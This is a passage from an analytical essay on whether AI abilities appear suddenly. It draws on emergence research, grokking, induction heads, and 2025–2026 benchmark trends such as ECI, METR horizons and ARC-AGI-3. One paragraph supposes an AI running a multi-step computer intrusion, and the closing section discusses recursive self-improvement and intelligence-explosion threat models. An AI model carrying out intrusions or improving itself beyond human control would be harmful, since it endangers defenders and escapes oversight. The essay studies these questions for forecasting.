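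The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues say language models may still have genuine emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had already found six BIG-bench tasks on which loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. They thought this didn't explain why the quality of intermediate steps should also rise suddenly, or at what size a score would start to climb.

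### When only the finished task counts

In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei replies that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. According to the article, 376 is a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34 is. That is true if you are studying how models learn, but an accountant needs the correct sum, 378, and can't use either answer.

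The same goes for any chain of steps that nobody checks along the way. Suppose a computer intrusion takes ten steps and one mistake gives the intruder away. An AI with an 80% chance of getting each step right fails about nine times in ten, while one with a 95% chance succeeds more often than not. A company defending against it would see a nuisance become a serious threat. So Schaeffer's result does not rule out a jump in impact.

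It does make such a jump easier to predict, because anyone who measures the individual steps can calculate the success rate on the whole task in advance. This is therefore not a discontinuity in capability. The rise is also not much steeper for longer tasks. As the error rate per step falls from 4% to 2%, 1% and 0.5%, the success rate on a hundred-step task goes from 2% to 13%, 37% and 61%. That rise takes three halvings of the error rate, much as in the ten-step case. It takes six years if errors halve every two years, and one year if they halve every four months.

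This assumes someone knows what the steps are and can score them. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities are still unpredictable in one sense, because the paper does not explain how to tell which scores will jump or when.

### Induction heads

Wei and Schaeffer compared finished models of different sizes. A single network can also change abruptly while it trains, and in small networks researchers can sometimes see what changed.

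The best-known example is the induction head. A transformer contains attention heads, which let each position in a text look back at earlier positions and take information from them. Suppose the name "Professor Okafor" appears once in a text, and later the word "Professor" comes up again. A model with induction heads can predict "Okafor" like this:

1. An attention head in an early layer marks each position with the token that came just before it. "Okafor" now carries the mark "Professor".
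2. When the model reaches the second "Professor", a head in a later layer looks for a position that carries this mark, and finds "Okafor".
3. That head copies "Okafor" into the model's prediction.

The later head is the induction head. The procedure works even for two words that never occurred together in training, so it comes fairly close to the rules over variables that Marcus says human thought needs.

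*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes a short period early in training when induction heads form and the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. The evidence that the heads cause the improvement is stronger for small models than for large ones.

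In this case the finished algorithm does appear almost all at once, because the later head cannot work until the early head is marking positions. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer that stayed at about 50% accuracy, then suddenly reached 99.99% as induction heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified transformer, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length, so a head takes about four times as long to form when the text is twice as long.

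### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that abilities can also jump during training. They trained small networks on artificial datasets, such as tables of sums with some entries left out. A network could learn all its training examples and still do no better than chance on the missing entries. If training continued long enough, it could learn to get those right too.

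Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network had learned addition modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them. It had worked out for itself how to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. To combine two rotations, it used trigonometric identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

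where a and b are the two numbers and w is a multiple of 2π/113, so that after 113 hours the rotation is back where it started.

Once they knew the algorithm, they could go back to earlier stages of training and look for traces of it. They measured how well the network did with only this circuit (the part that carries out the algorithm), and how well it did without it. Training fell into three phases:

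- Up to about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network memorized the examples.
- From then until about epoch 9,400, the circuit took shape, but the network's performance on new sums did not improve.
- By epoch 14,000, the network had dropped the memorized answers, and its accuracy on new sums had shot up.

The training method included a small penalty for large parameters, and the circuit needed smaller parameters than the memorized answers did. Once the circuit could do the sums, the network could drop the memorized answers and reduce the penalty. Until it dropped them, they interfered with its answers to new sums. The circuit therefore developed for about 8,000 epochs without a visible effect on the score, which then rose suddenly.

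*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases for other mathematical operations. But grokking may be less important outside mathematics. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced a weaker form of it with handwritten digits and film reviews, and only in a slightly unusual set-up.

Branwen had predicted this kind of switch from a table of sums to a procedure, but he expected a growing number of examples to cause it. Here the data stayed the same, and the model switched because the penalty was higher for the table than for the procedure.

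### Steinhardt's case that more is different

The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt says he likes data, but he thinks his colleagues rely too much on extending trends. He explained why in a series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*, whose title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that results from a quantitative one, and "phase transition" only for sharp changes.

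Steinhardt (2022), in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, gives four main examples of qualitative change in AI. One is cheap storage. Statistical translation was proposed in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. Its method needed millions of sentences, and a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Another example is deep learning, which performed worse than simpler methods until it had plenty of data and computation, and then far outperformed them. The other two are grokking and GPT-3's ability to translate when given a few examples in its prompt.

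He dates these changes to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concludes that they are becoming more frequent. If so, extending that pattern implies that other trends will break, which undermines extending trends as a way to predict the future. He told a commenter that researchers should base their predictions about equally on data and philosophical argument, instead of 95% on data.

Steinhardt concedes that his list probably favours recent events and ones that suit his argument. Two of the examples also look less abrupt than they did when he wrote. GPT-3's score on BLEU, a translation measure that counts matching strings of words, rose from 5 to 25 between 100 million and 400 million parameters, but Schaeffer and colleagues show in simulations that BLEU changes sharply when the error rate per token changes only slightly. The circuit behind grokking also turned out to grow gradually. The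 changes he lists in storage and computing power took decades.

His examples therefore support emergence in his broad sense better than they support phase transitions. They still count against naive forecasting. Someone in 1981 who extrapolated from the scores of existing translation programs would have missed the change of method, though the falling price of storage would have been a good clue. Christiano could accept all of this, because none of it requires the change to be abrupt.

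### Hundreds of training runs

Most graphs of emergent abilities show one model at each size, because large models are too expensive to train repeatedly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines things like a network's starting parameters.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew. Someone who trained only one model at each size could see either a sudden jump or a steady rise, depending on chance.

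The split remained when Zhao's team scored each answer by the loss on its worst digit, which changes smoothly if the model does, so strict marking didn't cause it. The jumps between individual models are therefore real, contrary to Schaeffer. But the size at which a jump appears is largely a matter of chance, so abilities don't each switch on at a set size. The researchers did find one abrupt threshold at three layers, where highly successful models first appeared, well before the size at which most networks succeeded.

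They also looked at MMLU, the 57-subject test. They wiped the final layers of a language model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with a few exam questions. With the right mixture, some of the retrained models scored near zero and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The models that scored near zero had not learned to answer in multiple-choice form. Wei and colleagues saw scores on this test rise above chance and suggested that answering questions on so many subjects might take a very large model. But part of the rise may have come from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

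In a grammar experiment that bears on Marcus's argument, small transformers learned to turn "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples, like Marcus's even numbers, fitted two rules, the English rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary, and a shortcut based on word order. In tests where the two rules gave different answers, three-layer networks scored about 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. More networks learned the English rule when other sentences in the training data showed more of English sentence structure. This supports Branwen's view that broader training helps a network find the general procedure. But some networks still learned the wrong rule, so Marcus is right that this kind of training doesn't guarantee the general rule.

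### What changes at the moment of a jump

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such jumps in Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated string. The probability it gave to the right answer stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned it.

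This suggests how jumps in ability during training could produce jumps between models of different sizes. If a small model's training ends before it would have learned a skill, the finished model lacks that skill.

The team then took the attention patterns from just after a jump and inserted them into the copy of the model saved just before it. Most of the new ability appeared at once, so the rest of what the model needed was already in place just before the jump. In an artificial task with 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of 16 inputs, a one-layer network's loss fell in a series of drops. A drop came when the network learned which inputs to attend to for one of the outputs. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right inputs, it learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

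In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a jump would occur. He trained 30 identical transformers with different seeds and recorded when each formed the early head that marks positions with the previous token. The models acquired induction in almost exactly the order in which they had formed this head, which appeared about 15% of a training run earlier. However, in an artificial language where the head was useful on its own, it gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which induction could not develop. A rule that combined several signs gave no false alarms. The paper is a single-author preprint about small models, and Howe could make his forecasts only because others had already worked out how induction heads function.

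Developers can often predict ordinary test scores too. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a project, DataDecide, that scored small models by the probability they assigned to the right answer. These scores made larger models' results on five common benchmarks over 80% predictable, using 0.01% of the computation. But *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) still lists emergent behaviour as an important difficulty in using small models to predict large ones.

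### Could one of the jumps be a core of generality?

If a model picks up thousands of narrow skills abruptly, each at a different time, its overall ability can still rise smoothly. That would explain why the loss curve is so regular when individual skills are not, and it fits Christiano's view that progress is continuous. But Yudkowsky claims that one of these skills matters far more than the others, and many small jumps are not much evidence against a rare large one.

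In these studies, induction heads come closest to being such a piece. They help with almost any text that repeats itself, and they form quickly. But they form early in training even in small language models, so they don't distinguish one generation of models from the next. A core of generality could, if it needed a network larger than any yet built. Zhao's three-layer threshold shows that a narrow skill can require a minimum network size, since hundreds of runs below the threshold produced no highly successful model.

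Ruthenis suggested that a core of generality might form inside a network while older routines still overrode it. Grokking is a small example, since memorized answers overrode a circuit that already worked. He expected the mechanism to jump first and the capability later, but in grokking the mechanism grew slowly, which is more encouraging because it leaves time to notice. However, Nanda's team could trace the circuit's growth only because they already knew the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that researchers typically develop measures of such growth from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nobody has described the algorithm of a core of generality, so researchers cannot check whether today's models contain part of one.

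Zhao's results suggest another way to look for a core. If a core behaves like the ability to add longer numbers, a few models above its minimum size should have it by chance, at sizes where most models still lack it. A company that trains one very large model at a time would probably miss them. Someone who trained hundreds of medium-sized models and tested each on unfamiliar kinds of problem might find one that did unusually well on all of them. Zhao and colleagues tested their models only on skills they had chosen in advance.

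## What measured progress since 2021 shows

Researchers can train hundreds of small networks and examine their inner workings, but most of the evidence about the largest models comes from test scores. These scores can show whether the best models' abilities jumped and whether the models gained abilities that critics said scaling would not produce.

A single test is a poor guide to the first question because it covers only a short period of progress. Early models score near zero and later ones near full marks, so the scores barely distinguish models at either end. Two organizations have built measures that cover a longer period.

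### One scale for many tests

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that scores on a test follow an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

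Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a sets how steep the curve is. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no test in common, but they can still be compared because models released in between took some of the same tests as each. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 130 points and GPT-5 150.

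| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The values come from several editions of Epoch's tables, which differ slightly, and each could be off by a few points.

Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up around April 2024. Before then the best score rose by about 8 points a year, and afterwards by about 15. The date is approximate, because the calculation finds a single moment of change, and Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. The likeliest cause is reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, but OpenAI did not release the first of these until September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best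 score has risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year, while models without reasoning training have gained only 6 points a year.

### A steeper slope is not a jump

Capability can grow almost twice as fast without skipping any intermediate level. A discontinuity would appear on Epoch's graph as a model far above the trend line for earlier models.

Among the early reasoning models, o1 is the best candidate for a jump. It scored about 6 points more than o1-mini, released three months earlier. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, scores would have risen by nearly 4 points in that time, so o1 was about two months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a jump is too demanding for a field that moves this quickly, but two months is still a small lead.

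The acceleration may also cover fewer skills than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of the four measures it checked, which focus heavily on mathematics and programming. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, which a computer can check in those fields. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in skills whose results are harder to check.

Figures from November 2026 suggest that progress inside at least one company has sped up further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on an index of benchmarks that Anthropic itself uses. METR warned that this index, too, measures tasks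 that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one step up, at Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. That reading no longer fits once the graph includes unreleased models. A company that withholds several improvements and then releases them together will appear to have made a sudden jump.

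### The length of task a model can finish

METR's own measure starts from how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization calculates it:

1. METR hires specialists to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
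2. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for acting on a computer, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time gets longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task the model can do. The model usually finishes much faster than the person.

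GPT-4's time horizon was about three and a half minutes. By METR's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in February 2025, GPT-5 reached three and a half hours that August, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though most later estimates are closer to four months. Epoch also finds that the horizon's growth sped up by about 40% in October 2024.

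Individual figures are uncertain. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first set of tasks and more than an hour longer on the second. In March 2026 METR also corrected an error that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The gap between two neighbouring models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between them.

The longer trend is more informative, and it includes a period when a jump seemed plausible. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because companies were about to spend far more on reinforcement learning (training by reward). That could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports that the horizon was instead doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Companies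 had greatly scaled up this training, and several had trained models much larger than GPT-4, but neither change produced a very large jump.

By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, few tasks remain that could show where it would start to fail, so a jump beyond that point might have gone unmeasured.

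METR published a replacement test on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to a second-hand account, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon in September would be about 3.3 times that of Opus 4.6 seven months earlier, or one doubling every four months. If those figures are right, the frontier stayed on trend while the old test was failing.

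Whether a leap looks large also depends on the scale. Each doubling of the time horizon adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined, but counted in doublings it is a step the same size as the others. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no measure of AI has equal intervals, as degrees Celsius do, so calling a model "a big leap" has no firm meaning. This is right about comparing the sizes of gains made at different levels. It matters less when judging whether a model arrived ahead of schedule, because a model that is two years early is early on any scale that ranks models in the same order.

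### How a test goes from 5% to 95% in a year

Single tests have risen far more abruptly than either measure. Epoch's formula shows why this can happen when the underlying capability is rising steadily. Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year and a test has a steepness of 0.42. The scores would then be:

| Time | Capability, compared with the test's difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before the test comes out | 14 points below | 0.3% |
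| When the test comes out | 7 points below | 5% |
| Three months later | 3.5 points below | 19% |
| Six months later | Equal | 50% |
| Nine months later | 3.5 points above | 81% |
| A year later | 7 points above | 95% |
| Eighteen months later | 14 points above | 99.7% |

The gain is the same 7 points every six months, but it adds less than 5 percentage points to the score in the first six months of the table and 45 in the next six. As Epoch AI puts it, on a steep curve "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". With a steepness of 0.21, the rise from 5% to 95% would take two years instead of one.

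FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, could be a case of this. The best model scored about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two scores come from different versions of the test. The first had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. If some correct answers were marked wrong in 2025, the rise was a little smaller than it looks.

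A second test, ARC-AGI-3, is harder to explain in this way. It consists of unfamiliar computer games. The best score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.50%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports that two newer models did no better that spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the start of September.

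If the ECI was rising at 16 points a year, the steepness in the formula must be about 0.36 to produce the rise on FrontierMath, close to the example above, and about 0.8 to produce the rise on ARC-AGI-3. Either ARC-AGI-3's curve is unusually steep, or the models' ability to handle unfamiliar games rose much faster than their general ability.

The scoring makes a steep curve more plausible. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of two games but scored only 2.04% on one and 0.15% on the other. A test that gives so little credit for partial success will show almost no progress until models can play whole games well, like Schaeffer's arithmetic tests that counted only perfect answers. Still, ARC Prize, which has watched every major model attempt these games, says Astra represents "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". This is the best evidence from 2026 for a discontinuity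 in capability, although it comes from a single test.

### What the ARC tests were for

The ARC tests are based on the ideas of François Chollet, an AI researcher who published the first one in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he thought a fair test should use tasks the system has never seen and require no knowledge beyond basics such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object.

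In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so a model that had only stored patterns from its training data should fail, however large it was. For years, models did fail. GPT-3 scored 0%, and four years later the much larger and better-trained GPT-4o scored about 5%. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, which makes it harder for a program to try every possibility.

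ARC Prize says in its *Leaderboard* notes that the first two tests measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third, ARC-AGI-3, requires an agent to adapt as it goes. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 handmade games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

The failures in the spring of 2026 were much like the ones Marcus has described since the 1990s. ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found three common faults:

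- The models noticed what an action did but did not turn it into a general rule. In one game, Opus saw within six moves that one button rotated a container and another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container to the right angle before dipping it.
- They mistook new games for famous ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.
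- They won a level without understanding why. Opus passed the first level of one game while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required shapes to be matched and pushed, and Opus kept clicking.

### What changed before the scores rose

Training larger models on more text barely raised scores on the first ARC test, where GPT-4o scored 5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had changed training by teaching o3 to reason and giving it practice on ARC's public puzzles, and had changed inference (running the finished model) by letting it reason at length about each new puzzle. By 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle.

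Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from changes outside the model. Models take the test through a harness, a program that shows them the game, passes on their moves and controls what they can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. In July OpenAI turned on two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol without changing the model itself. One preserves its reasoning between moves, and the other condenses long histories. With the official harness, no leading model had got past the first level of the container game that Opus 4.7 had failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

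ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same kind of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9% and cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $19,000. OpenAI advertised the higher figure, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI had claimed a new era based on it. The lower figure is the right one for comparing models over time, since ARC Prize tested the earlier models in the same way. The higher figure is a better measure of what the model can do when it is allowed to remember its own thinking, as people are.

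In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of a series of its models, measured before any further training. The figures help to separate the effect of larger-scale pretraining from that of everything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

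If the series is roughly right, the ECI rose by more than 25 points while the quantity in Kaplan's scaling laws was nearly flat at one of the leading companies. This shows that the 2020 recipe of more text and more parameters did not produce most of the gains in those years. It does not show that scaling had failed, because companies were still adding computation but using more of it for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

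### Why ARC Prize and Marcus deny that this is AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived (Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). ARC Prize disagrees, although on its test, a set of small puzzle games, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while real situations often have neither. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person can, and the games cover only a few skills.

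Marcus also denied in September that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported. He has objected in *Nature* that high scores on known kinds of test do not show flexible competence. ARC-AGI-3 partly meets this objection because its official score comes from games that ARC Prize does not publish. A developer can still train a model on the public games and thousands of imitations, which would make the format familiar, but the model would still have to discover the rules of each hidden game.

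Marcus could make a better case from his old distinction between open and closed domains. ARC Prize describes its games as "deterministic" and "closed-ended", which makes them closed domains, like Go. But a Go program plays millions of games before it plays well, while Astra learned each new game as it played, in fewer moves than most people needed. Learning something unfamiliar from little experience is much of what Marcus said these systems lacked.

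Astra's method is awkward for both Marcus and his critics. ARC Prize observed that the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. This closely resembles the explicit, symbolic model of the world that Marcus called indispensable in 2020, but a neural network produced it in text after training, without anyone building it in. Marcus can say that symbols played the role he predicted, though his critics can reply that the network did not need an engineer to supply them.

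### Reliability outside the tests

Astra, the model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, did badly at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients had paid people to do, such as design and data analysis, and counts those where the AI's result is as good as the professional's. *Claude Fable 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, reports that Astra succeeded on 20.8% of the projects. Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 17.9%, and its successor, released less than three months later, on 41.3%. Anthropic chose which results to publish and Astra is a rival's model, but even on these figures Anthropic's best model fails on more than half the projects.

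METR found a similar weakness in judgement in its November tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the resulting tests useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. A computer can't check the answers to either task, and reinforcement learning has the most trouble with tasks of this kind.

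Experience with newer models is mixed too. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what its user wanted. He says most reactions to it have been negative. The piece is a collection of opinions, but it describes a failure that a test with clearly stated questions would miss.

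These results make METR's long horizons easier to misread. METR's tasks have clear instructions and are scored automatically. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it has found that models do much worse when people grade the whole result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen, but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

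The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, saying that the charts badly mislead people about what AI can do. He cites the companies' own records of everyday work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* figures for October, agents succeeded without help at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. METR's chart would suggest a similar success rate for tasks about ten times as long. Naam is right that a week on METR's chart does not mean a week of ordinary work. But the success rate at OpenAI was 23% in March, so performance on messier tasks has been improving quickly from a lower level.

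Averages also hide which tasks a model fails. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its mistakes were random, nearly all of the tasks would have mixed results. Instead, it seems to have been unable to solve some kinds of problem, even though it reliably solved others of the same length. This is close to what Marcus means by "pointillistic" intelligence, although human specialists would also find some two-hour tasks outside their field impossible.

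### What each position led one to expect

On whether progress is sudden or continuous, Christiano's view fits the broad measures best. He expected overall progress to stay steady even when the method changed, and reasoning models are a good test of that. The first ones were at most a few months ahead of the trend, and later ones improved at a regular pace. Christiano expected investment and progress to accelerate in general, but he did not predict that progress would speed up in 2024.

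The sudden rise on ARC-AGI-3 fits his view less well, but it has some of the features he expects of progress in a neglected field. OpenAI tripled a model's score by turning on two settings, which suggests that the leading companies had not put much effort into this test before the summer. Scores rose more slowly on problems that companies had been working on for years. However, nobody offered this explanation before the scores rose, which makes it less convincing.

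Yudkowsky expected the time between first competence and superhuman performance to keep shrinking, and the ARC tests fit that forecast. Language models did poorly on the first test for five years. On the second, their scores rose from single digits to more than 75% in about a year, and on the third, from under 1% to 63% in less than six months. FrontierMath is less relevant to his view, because he said in 2021 that he would be fine with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis.

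The steady rise of the ECI is only weak evidence against his view, since he expects the jump to come when a model acquires a core of generality, and he can say that none has yet. He responded to OpenAI's graph of pretraining loss by writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on it. That is a fair criticism of using loss to predict capabilities, but the ECI and the time horizon were predictable a year or so ahead, even though nobody could say which skills would come next.

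Marcus's position gave reason to expect the failures of spring 2026, when models with expert knowledge of mathematics could not learn a simple game. It also implied that more text and more parameters would not be enough, and o3's leap on the first ARC test, after years of tiny gains from larger models, is good evidence for this. But a few months after the spring failures, a transformer beat most people at learning unfamiliar games, though its developers had not given it a structured model of the world. Marcus's position gave no reason to expect that. His remaining case rests mainly on models' unreliable work and poor judgement, for which the evidence is strong, although some of the numbers have doubled within a year.

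## Can AI research done by AI cause a sudden jump?

The jumps that Yudkowsky, Ruthenis and Byrnes describe mostly depend on a new mechanism, such as a core of generality. Recursive self-improvement could produce a jump without a new mechanism, if models of a familiar kind became good enough at AI research for each to help build one that is better at it. The trends measured so far don't rule this out, because people did most of the research behind them.

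In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term "recursive self-improvement" even to cases where people still do almost all the work. METR (2026) notes that others reserve it for a fully autonomous process, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Weak feedback is not new, since engineers have long used computers to design better computers.

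### The nuclear pile

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argued that before there is an AI that is great at self-improvement, there will be one that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied, in Yudkowsky and Christiano, that feedback loops don't work so smoothly, and returned to his example of the nuclear pile. A splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, a population that starts at N₀ reaches, after n generations,

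$$N = N_0\,k^{n}$$

With k at 0.999, 10,000 generations shrink the neutron population to about 0.00005 of its starting size. With k at 1.001, they multiply it about 22,000 times. A 0.2% change in k therefore separates a reaction that dies out from one that runs away. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that this analogy is about how quickly a single pile goes from almost inert to extremely reactive, not about how much more powerful atomic bombs were than chemical ones.

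But the calculation leaves out how long a generation lasts. At a factor of 1.001, one doubling takes 693 generations. That is 0.07 seconds if a generation lasts a ten-thousandth of a second, but nearly 350 years if a generation is a six-month cycle of building a new AI model. With a factor of 1.5 per six-month cycle, a doubling takes about ten months. So how suddenly things change depends on how long a generation lasts and how far the factor is above 1.

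The Chicago pile of 1942 shows how much the size of the multiplication factor matters. Its factor was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. Enrico Fermi let it run for 28 minutes before shutting it down. The number of neutrons had grown about 16,000-fold, but nobody was in danger. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines some unexpected effect raising the factor to 1.02 before anyone could drop in the emergency cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. It concludes that America would now have a "Chicago Exclusion Zone" if that had happened.

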